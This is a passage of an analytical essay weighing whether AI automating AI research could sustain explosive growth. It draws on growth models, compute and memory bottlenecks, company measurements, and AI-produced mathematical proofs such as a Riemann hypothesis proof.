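Estimates of the ratio vary widely between fields. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) cites about one third for the whole economy, which is too low for automating research alone to sustain steady growth with a constant population. For computer chips, the ratio is about five if chip research gained nothing from advances elsewhere, and for software it appears to be above one. The argument for self-feeding growth is therefore much stronger for research on AI than for technology in general, though MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of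 accelerating progress in AI software at only about 50%.

### Loops take time

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each better AI immediately started work on its successor. Ord points out that each cycle of improvement takes time, which he calls the "generation time", and that growth can become infinitely fast only if this time shrinks towards zero.

He illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after takes six months, and speed becomes infinite by the end of the fourth year. If instead no doubling can take less than three months, because factories need at least that long to make new chips, the first four doublings take 45 months. After that, speed doubles every three months, which is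 a constant 16-fold rise each year.

Ord thinks AI progress could plausibly speed up while AI takes over research, settle at a fast steady rate, and then level off. The ceilings he lists include the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and a shortage of data on some subjects. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, agree that such limits usually bend fast growth into an S-shaped curve, but add that it is unknown at what point the limits would start to matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect a plateau, but a distant one, because they estimate that language models need roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as people do. So those who expect self-feeding growth also expect it to stall eventually, though at a much higher level than today's.

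### Tasks that only people can do

In the bottleneck view, limits on growth would appear much earlier. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2019 that fast progress on some tasks cannot sustain fast overall growth if other essential tasks lag. As machines make some work cheap, the work they cannot do takes a growing share of total cost. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol.

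Tadepalli (2026) applies their model to AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. A company has *L* human researchers, and AI can do a share *a* of the research tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. When σ is below one, the scarcest kind of work limits research.

Suppose AI could do its share of the tasks in unlimited quantities. All the people would move to the remaining tasks, and research effort still could not exceed

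$$L\,(1-a)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

If σ is zero, extra work on one task cannot make up for less on another, and the ceiling is simply *L*/(1−*a*). With 90 per cent of tasks automated, each remaining task gets ten times as many people, so research can go at most ten times as fast. If σ is higher, the ceiling is higher too, because the plentiful AI work partly makes up for the scarce human work. As a multiple of what the people could do alone, the ceiling is:

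| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 134,000 |

Tadepalli's main estimate of σ is 0.61, but he considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible, so the formula alone cannot show whether the human tasks matter much. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* finds that much depends on this assumption, since without bottlenecks, automating 13 per cent of tasks would be enough for explosive growth. The article treats bottlenecks as important, but finds that automating new tasks fast enough can offset them.

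In Tadepalli's model, growth feeds itself only if AI's capability and efficiency improve together. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and improving it raises the ceiling on research effort. Efficiency is the amount of research a unit of computing power does on those tasks, and improving it brings actual effort closer to the ceiling. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck, while if only capability improves, the same AI workforce has to cover more tasks and total effort cannot exceed the sum of human and AI effort.

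Like λ/(1−φ), each condition requires a return on research to exceed one. Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency by comparing how fast AI became more efficient, about 2.5-fold each year, with how fast staff numbers at leading AI companies grew, about 2.4-fold each year. This gives a return of 1.07, which is barely enough. The return on capability, which measures how fast the ceiling rises, is 3.45. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within plausible ranges, though he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion.

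The estimates are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Published measures of efficiency growth range from about 9 per cent a year to more than threefold a year, and this input affects the result more than any other. If he had also counted growth in computing power as research effort, the return on efficiency would have been lower. His model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fits two models to data from four AI companies, and this limit could be tight or loose depending on which model is used.

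The capability estimate uses "time horizons" published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes in 50 per cent of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it, and that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. Under these assumptions, the human share must shrink towards zero as the horizon keeps doubling.

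But some research work may not resemble METR's test tasks. Ord notes that even an infinite time horizon would show perfect reliability only on the kind of task in the test. If a tenth of research depends on something else, such as judging which questions are worth asking, automation stops at 90 per cent and the ceiling stays at 370 times human effort, so an enormous boom would still end in a stall.

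### What the companies have measured

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to measure the automated share directly. According to Tadepalli, it divided its research on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervise the work Claude leads, so the share that AI can do alone is probably smaller. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that AI is already speeding up its work, but that AI able to design its own successor without help does not exist yet and is not inevitable.

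OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people decide what to work on. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical, and in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, also from September, he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

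Outside evidence is scarcer. Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up, mostly by helping researchers rather than working alone. If that means 80 per cent of the extra speed, AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast as in the earlier period.

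The ceiling formula gives a similar number. If Claude could do 26 per cent of the tasks alone and σ were 0.61, research effort could rise to at most 2.2 times its unaided level. The match is partly luck, because the formula leaves out AI's speed-up of tasks that people lead. But it suggests that this level of automation can at most roughly double research effort, and that going much further depends on automating more tasks.

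An earlier acceleration has a different explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI abilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Nearly two years after that speed-up began, in February 2026, Claude still led under 1 per cent of Anthropic's research. Epoch AI notes that the speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

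None of these figures shows whether λ exceeds 1−φ. In the worked example, doubling research effort raises the pace of progress by 52 per cent whether growth later speeds up or slows down. Companies also keep adding staff and computers, which would raise the pace even without a feedback loop. A better test would check whether each doubling of the research put in keeps yielding more than a doubling of efficiency.

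*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, presents simple models of how AI may speed up AI research. METR (2026) wants to use these models to judge whether capabilities will grow faster than they have over the past five years. Tadepalli says the paper's approach, which relies on measuring how strongly progress responds to research overall, needs fewer assumptions than his model but makes less use of historical data. Even good measurements may not settle the question, because, as Ord points out, returns over a limited period cannot show whether growth will eventually explode.

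### The historical explanations in these terms

Each explanation for the earlier stalls corresponds to some part of these models, though none of the modellers makes the comparison. Mokyr's thin knowledge base and the slowdown in Lin's random draws both correspond to a high value of 1−φ. An AI boom would avoid this kind of stall if AI produced new understanding as well as searching faster among known ideas.

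Closed institutions can reduce research effort, *R*. When Chaney's scholars turned from astronomy to law, research effort fell although no astronomical knowledge had been lost. The equation for AI assumes that every gain in efficiency goes back into research, but a company could use the gains to serve customers, or a government could forbid some of the research. If each doubling of *A* raises research effort by only 41 per cent because customers get the rest, the effect is the same as cutting λ from 0.6 to 0.3. With 1−φ at 0.5, each doubling then lowers the growth rate by 13 per cent instead of raising it by 7 per cent.

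Elvin's trap corresponds to a low σ. Just as another farmer added little to the harvest in a crowded valley, another million AI researchers may add little if research is held up by work that only people can do. How much a scarce input slows growth depends on how important that input is. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if machines did all the work and land received 5 per cent of income, output would grow 20 times as fast as technology. In the invented rice valley, where the harvest depends on the square root of the number of people, land's share is half, so the same formula gives a factor of two. Both figures assume that other inputs can partly replace land, and if they cannot, growth stops.

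The incentives also differ from those Elvin describes, because AI companies have a strong reason to automate the tasks that still need expensive researchers. Yet faster invention can reduce the reward for inventing, because an inventor profits only until somebody finds a better method. Trammell and Korinek describe a model in which automating part of research slows growth for this reason.

Conquest and plague correspond to a sudden loss of *R*. If a war permanently destroyed half of the computing power, the growth rate would fall by 34 per cent with λ at 0.6. It would return to its earlier level after *A* had doubled six times if 1−φ is 0.5, but never if 1−φ is 0.8.

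The models have no term for losing *A* itself. In the research equation, technology can only improve, so the equation can produce a stall but not a reversal. A version that allowed for losses like the silting of Egypt's canals would subtract upkeep from each year's improvement. Ord comes closest, with a term for the strain of running a larger and more complex system, but he uses it only to make growth level off.

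## Whether AI adds new knowledge or uses up the old

If earlier bursts of invention ended because people had used up what they knew, how long an AI boom lasts depends on where AI gets its ideas. Language models learn from what people have already written. If they can only recombine it, they will exhaust it sooner than people would have, because they work faster. If they can also explain why things work and help run new experiments, they will add to knowledge as they use it.

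In Lin's model of invention as random draws, the first kind of boom would fade quickly. A million draws from a fixed range of results yield only about 14 improvements. AI that made a thousand times as many attempts would find only about seven more, unless science also widened the range.

But recombining old knowledge can also create new knowledge. Newcomen's engine recombined old knowledge, and the study of such engines led to thermodynamics. It is more useful to ask whether AI's results lead to further results, which the ratio *r* in Mokyr's feedback loop measures.

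### Mokyr's reasons for optimism

Mokyr expects AI to strengthen the loop, according to *Will AI drive the next wave of innovation—or stall it?*, an account by the business school CEIBS of a speech he gave there in March 2026. AI can sift far more data than a person can and suggest what to analyse next.

His example of such a tool is the laser, which researchers applied in scores of fields. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, suggests that AI may matter more as a source of ideas nobody had considered than in ordinary workplaces. If so, AI could raise *r* in many sciences at once without making any great discovery by itself. Mokyr does not claim to be certain, and he concedes in one of his Nobel lecture slides that "a lot can go wrong".

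Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 economics prize with Mokyr, expects AI's part in creativity and knowledge production to add at least 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, on top of 0.68 points from automating the production of goods and services (Caixin Global, 2026). Over ten years, 0.4 points a year would leave productivity about 4 per cent higher, which is useful but far less than the century of progress in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse think possible.

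### What AI has proved in mathematics

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where AI improved so fast in 2026 that judgements from the spring are already out of date. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the collection of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found published solutions that the keeper of the list had missed, which showed that it was good at searching the literature but added no new mathematics.

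*A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, an essay by cpwalker that applies Mokyr's ideas to AI, cites Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, as saying that AI tools had helped to resolve about fifty Erdős problems by March 2026. Tao also said that AI had stopped producing solutions on its own, and that it succeeded on only 1 or 2 per cent of the problems people gave it.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and grouped the results into 372 families. If each family answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9 per cent of them. This isn't directly comparable with Tao's figure, because OpenAI chose which problems to set and which results to publish.

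OpenAI's first withdrawals were a paper with a sign error and two others that relied on its argument, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more. By late November it had translated about 42 per cent of the main results into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the manuscripts to prove correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

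A count of manuscripts also overstates how much mathematicians have learned. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty papers close to his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he thought only seven were relevant, and only one had been checked with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

The next big result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is much harder to dismiss. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, a day after the release, the organisations that maintain Lean and its library of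 mathematics certified both the statement and the proof as correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems because solving one should take either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If he is right, the proof contains at least one of these, although a new connection is itself a very valuable recombination of existing ideas. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps that he had not mastered. This is strong evidence that AI can do more than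 routine work, but weaker evidence that it can choose a fruitful direction by itself.

### Rising costs and narrower topics

Pessimists point out that research tends to get more expensive as a field matures. Their standard example, which CEIBS also cites, is Eroom's law ("Moore's law" spelled backwards). The inflation-adjusted cost of developing a drug that American regulators approve has roughly doubled every nine years since 1950, a rise of about 8 per cent a year. If AI halved that cost and the old trend then resumed, the cost would return to its earlier level in nine years.

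The trend is hard to reconcile with Mokyr's argument because biologists' instruments improved enormously over the same period. But a new drug also has to pass long trials and compete with existing medicines, so its cost depends on more than how hard new ideas are to find.

In mathematics, AI has made some ideas very cheap. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the computing needed to solve ten open problems would cost about 2,000 dollars in total at OpenAI's usual prices, excluding the cost of training the model. Harder problems may cost far more. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the flow of liquids and gases. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), two mathematicians who had been working on the problem,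 Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas and spent about 15 million dollars on computing. OpenAI denies their allegations. If the sum is even roughly right, that problem cost tens of thousands of times as much as each of the ten did on average.

AI may also draw scientists towards well-studied subjects. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations.

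To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used a language model to place each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar topics lie close together. They then compared how widely batches of AI papers and batches of other papers spread across that space. The AI papers spread 4.63 per cent less widely, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22 per cent less. They attribute this to AI working best where data are plentiful. If so, scientists are following the rewards, as the Islamic scholars Chaney studied did.

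These figures show that AI papers cluster more tightly than other papers, but not that science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers were only 0.75 per cent of the total, so they cannot yet have changed the breadth of science much. Most of them used older methods, such as programs trained to classify images, and the study left out mathematics and computer science. The study also found that teams using AI had 1.99 junior scientists on average, compared with 2.89 in other teams. This may matter more in the long run, because if it continues, fewer people will be training to understand what AI finds.

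Training methods could narrow the models' own output. cpwalker describes a 2026 proof by Li, Oh and Li about a common safeguard that penalises a model for straying too far from its original behaviour. The safeguard also suppresses unusual answers, and rewards meant to encourage exploration mostly strengthen answers the model already gives often. Li, Oh and Li also propose a correction, so this fault in current methods is not a permanent limit.

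### Where a computer can check the answer

Mathematics suits AI partly because a program like Lean can reject thousands of a model's bad arguments without taking up anyone's time. Companies can also use automatic checks in training to reward the model for each correct answer. But experts have to judge a model's interpretation of a surprising result, and they often disagree.

cpwalker gives the example of Kosmos, a research system from October 2025 that searches the literature, analyses data and writes up findings. Its statements were accurate 85 per cent of the time on data analysis and 82 per cent on literature review, but only 57.9 per cent when it had to interpret results together. Newer systems probably score higher, so the gap between the tasks is more telling than the figures themselves.

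Even in mathematics, a computer can do only part of the checking. Google DeepMind analysed 200 solutions to Erdős problems that its research agent Aletheia had proposed. It found that 68.5 per cent were fundamentally flawed, 25 per cent were technically correct but missed the point of the problem, and only 6.5 per cent were meaningfully correct. The proof checker Lean could have rejected the flawed solutions, but a mathematician would still have had to discard about four that missed the point for each good one.

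Laboratories have no equivalent of Lean. If an AI system's ideas about a disease were right as often as Aletheia's solutions, about one time in fifteen, and each took three months to test, a laboratory testing them one at a time would wait almost four years, on average, for each success. More ideas of the same quality would not shorten the wait. The AI would have to produce better ideas or help build laboratories that can test several at once.

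AI can speed up the work between experiments. Biomni, an agent built at Stanford, took 20 minutes to complete a type of study that links genetic variants to disease and typically takes months of specialist analysis. But it used data that people had already collected. Faster analysis could produce a burst of discoveries from existing data, after which discovery would slow to the pace at which laboratories produce new data.

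Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that better mathematics could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. It might, but the Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical use, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that AI's ability to solve such problems doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

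### Proofs that nobody can explain

AI could leave scientists, like the Song gunpowder makers, with results they cannot explain. Alpöge conceded that his summary of the parts of the Riemann hypothesis proof that Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the full proof would fill about 60,000 pages. A rival draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI is about 900 pages long, and mathematicians are still checking it.

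Researchers can build on a mathematical result without understanding its proof. Many theorems rested on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and since AI's proof of it they no longer depend on a guess. OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, spared the number theorist Dongryul Kim some technical difficulties, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article. Kim doubts that anyone understands the proof, which mathematicians had not yet verified. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a result must be intelligible and give people insight to count as a proof.

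So results people don't understand can still lead to further innovation, but probably less than results they do understand. Hector Pasten, a Chilean mathematician, told Scientific American that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was both correct and understood would be "something like a Rosetta Stone" for translating between branches of mathematics. An answer without the ideas behind it would not give mathematicians new methods for other problems.

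Opacity also makes it easier to claim too much. Lean confirms that the code proves a formal statement, but people have to check that the statement means what they think it does. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found different proofs in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code. In October OpenAI announced that it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. According to the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the released code establishes only a weak form of existence, which the rules of the million-dollar prize explicitly exclude.

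Nobody in eleventh-century Song China could have looked up why gunpowder exploded, but every step of Alpöge's proof is in the code. Mathematicians need to shorten and organise an existing explanation, and AI can help with that too. Within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write readable accounts of it. Explaining the Riemann proof will probably take far less time than explaining spectacles did.

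The natural sciences may have more trouble. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, learned from protein structures that laboratories had already worked out and can now predict others. It also estimates how reliable each prediction is, so biologists have more guidance than ships' surgeons had from Lind's trial of lemons. But it does not give step-by-step reasoning that they could check or apply to a different problem.

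### Findings that would settle the dispute

The most direct test would be to count the new results that other researchers derive from OpenAI's 722 manuscripts over the next few years, and compare that with the number derived from human papers on similar problems. If the AI papers lead to fewer, AI is using up old knowledge faster than it adds new knowledge. The drop in engagement that Hao and colleagues found is a bad sign, but most of their evidence comes from older tools.

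OpenAI could also publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, as Sutherland has asked. Researchers could then give the model those problems again, along with its own published results. If it solved many more of them, its earlier work would have extended what it could do. The test would have to use the same model, because a better one would solve more problems even without those results.

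A slowdown in one AI technique would do little to settle whether AI-driven innovation is stalling. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people disagree about AI's future mainly because they hold different views of technological history. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, thinks every technology levels off and is then replaced by a better one. A sceptic and a follower of Kurzweil could therefore both see the same plateau as evidence for their view.

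In medicine, the best evidence that AI adds new knowledge would be a lasting fall in the cost per approved drug. Trials take years, so drugs that AI helps to design today will not affect that figure until the 2030s.

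## Whether compute, power or a war could cap AI research

AI can produce plenty of ideas for improving AI, but testing them usually means training models on expensive chips. A shortage of compute, the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI models, could limit AI research much as a shortage of land limited farming in the Yangzi delta. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a war there could set back AI as the Jurchen conquest set back Song iron production.

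### Whether researchers can replace computers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether AI companies can make up for scarce compute with more or better researchers. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over that decade compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, from how far the companies shifted towards compute as its relative price fell. Here σ is between compute and researchers rather than between tasks.

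Two ways of estimating σ gave opposite answers. The first model assumes that research depends on the total amount of compute, and it put σ at 2.58. At that value, if compute became half as expensive relative to pay, a company would use about six times as much of it per researcher. The second model assumes that research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even though compute became cheaper. This version put σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically no different from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

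To see why the difference matters, suppose that researchers and compute count equally at the start. AI then multiplies the research workforce while the compute for experiments stays fixed. As a multiple of its starting level, research effort becomes:

| Research workforce | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| × 10 | 1.82 | 4 |
| × 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| × 1,000 | 2.00 | 266 |

If σ is 0.5, research effort can never more than double, however many AI researchers a company runs. If σ is 2, there is no ceiling. Better software supplies more AI researchers, who improve the software again, and progress can outpace hardware as long as λ exceeds 1−φ. When σ is below one, growth speeds up only if φ exceeds one. That would require each discovery to make the next so much easier that a fixed number of people could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu think is implausible.

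Their data cannot show which model is right. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They concede that this keeps the number of large experiments constant, and that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The first estimate also depends heavily on their choices, falling to 1.49 if they use only the years from 2020 and to 0.89 if they calculate the price of compute differently. They describe these results as similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold for whether compute is a bottleneck.

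Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They suggest that companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost as much as doubling both, compute is not holding research back.

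Cunningham and colleagues also estimate roughly that each extra point on Epoch AI's index of AI abilities would have to raise research productivity by 15 per cent for AI research to speed itself up without more compute. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. Anthropic's staff estimate that using Claude makes them four times as productive, which is probably too high, but even that works out at only 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise. For now, though, AI progress seems to need a growing supply of compute, so a shortage would slow it.

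### Forecasts of memory and power shortages

According to Genewein and colleagues, the amount of computing a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold each year, and companies' spending on chips grows about 2.5-fold. If the supply of chips stopped growing, at most the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms would remain.

Memory was the clearest shortage in late 2026. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy. CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026) reports that Samsung has already sold its entire 2027 output of HBM4, a recent generation, and that demand for HBM is about twice the supply. Newer generations need larger chips with more metal layers, which take up more factory capacity. The shortage has spread to ordinary memory because manufacturers are switching production to HBM.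 Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar* reports that the contract price of a common memory chip rose from about $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by several years. SK Hynix, another large manufacturer, expects it to last longest (Root.cz, *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*). The head of Team Group, which sells memory products, expects it to end sooner (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Two market research firms, TrendForce and Sigmaintell, expect it to end even sooner (Tom's Hardware, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*; Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*).

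| Forecaster | Business | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Makes memory chips | Demand exceeds capacity until 2030 |
| Samsung | Makes memory chips | Shortage worsens in 2027 and continues in 2028 |
| Team Group | Sells memory products | Worst until mid-2027, balance unlikely before late 2028 |
| TrendForce | Market research | Prices steady from mid to late 2027, then fall in 2028 |
| Sigmaintell | Market research | Gap narrows in 2027, possible downturn in 2029 |

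Companies that sell memory benefit when customers expect a shortage. The head of computer maker Acer accuses them of exaggerating the shortage to protect their profits, but Acer buys memory, so he has the opposite interest. CNews reports that SK Hynix has sold practically all its output up to 2029, but Root.cz reports only that long-term contracts cover more than half of the company's planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. The market researchers' dates are probably the better guide.

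A shortage can also end because demand falls. TrendForce expects the memory shortage to ease partly because high prices have put consumers off and Chinese cloud companies are ordering less. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns that manufacturers could build too many factories. Memory may slow AI research for two or three years, but companies can expand its supply, whereas the supply of land is fixed.

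Electricity is harder to forecast. A one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. If its computing power grew fourfold a year, roughly the recent pace for the largest training runs, and the work its chips did per unit of electricity grew 1.5-fold a year, it would need 19 gigawatts after three years. The world can produce that much. The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that all data centres together would use slightly under 3 per cent of the world's electricity in 2030. Delivering that much power to one place is much harder, because it takes new lines, transformers and local residents' consent.

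Some communities are already refusing data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition, and projects worth 85 billion dollars over three years. Tom's Hardware reports heavy losses for data centre measures in the American midterm elections that November. Local opposition therefore limits where companies can build, but a company that loses one site can often try another.

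### Whether scarcity leads to cheaper AI

In Elvin's trap, labour was cheap and materials were scarce. If AI makes research labour plentiful while compute stays scarce, the people directing the research have good reason to look for ways to save compute, just as Lin argued that Chinese farmers had reason to look for ways to save land. This seems to be happening, and some later estimates put the yearly gain from better algorithms at sixfold or even tenfold rather than threefold.

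Earlier researchers had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that much of this gain depends on having ever more compute. They trained small models, added or removed improvements one at a time, and measured how much compute each saved. Even with improvements they knew only from other studies, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain.

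They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The older design needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. So the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute used. When they extended the trend to the compute levels of 2023, two changes accounted for 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct (measured in doublings). These were the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data.

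This is a long extrapolation, because their largest model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and leading models have many thousands of times as many. But it casts doubt on whether better algorithms would deliver a threefold gain every year without more hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the source of the sixfold estimate, also says gains may be larger for models trained with more compute.

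In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion occurred in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Three of the four estimates he combined for the rate of efficiency progress come from training, so if Gundlach and colleagues are right, his result of 49 per cent is probably too high for a world in which compute has stopped growing.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute was used to develop 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with only eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

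He counted only the experiments that inventors published, so they probably used more compute than he recorded, although they might have needed less if their experiments had been more efficient. The compute used to develop a typical innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 would need the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. Still, the two studies are compatible. The transformer's inventors developed it on a single machine with eight chips, but its largest savings appeared only on far bigger computers. If compute were scarce, inventors might therefore still have plenty of ideas, but each would save less.

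### When cheap AI labour stops helping

Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI research could have a "growth spurt" and then stall. AI will probably improve some parts of the training process much faster than others, especially those where it can check the results easily. Suppose training has two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient but cannot improve the other. The compute needed falls only to 50.5 per cent of the original amount, so training becomes not quite twice as efficient. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

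Abundant labour could also weaken the incentive to improve it. In the table for σ = 0.5, going from 100 times the workforce to 1,000 times adds less than 1 per cent to research effort. A company in that position would pay almost nothing for better AI researchers, which is a version of Elvin's trap.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because AI labour depends on compute. Ord models AI labour as compute multiplied by efficiency. A company can use the same chips for AI researchers or for experiments, and switch between them as the returns change. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running AI to write its own code had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started below 1 per cent. OpenAI apparently still gained more from extra AI labour than from the experiments it could have run instead, which suggests that it had not yet reached the point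 where more AI labour adds little.

American export controls are a partial test of whether scarcity encourages invention. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Chinese developers turned to models that need less compute, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), and DeepSeek built two of its best-known models using H800s, which Nvidia had made to comply with the rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty chip companies that found no evidence the controls hindered innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents.

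Patents and spending measure effort, though, and the companies could still have fallen further behind. Chinese firms also stockpiled chips and rented foreign computers, so they never faced the full shortage. According to Tom's Hardware, companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia now need an American export licence before they can receive AI servers with Nvidia chips. If this closes some of the ways around the controls, the next few years will be a better test of how a chip shortage affects Chinese firms.

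### How long it would take to replace Taiwan

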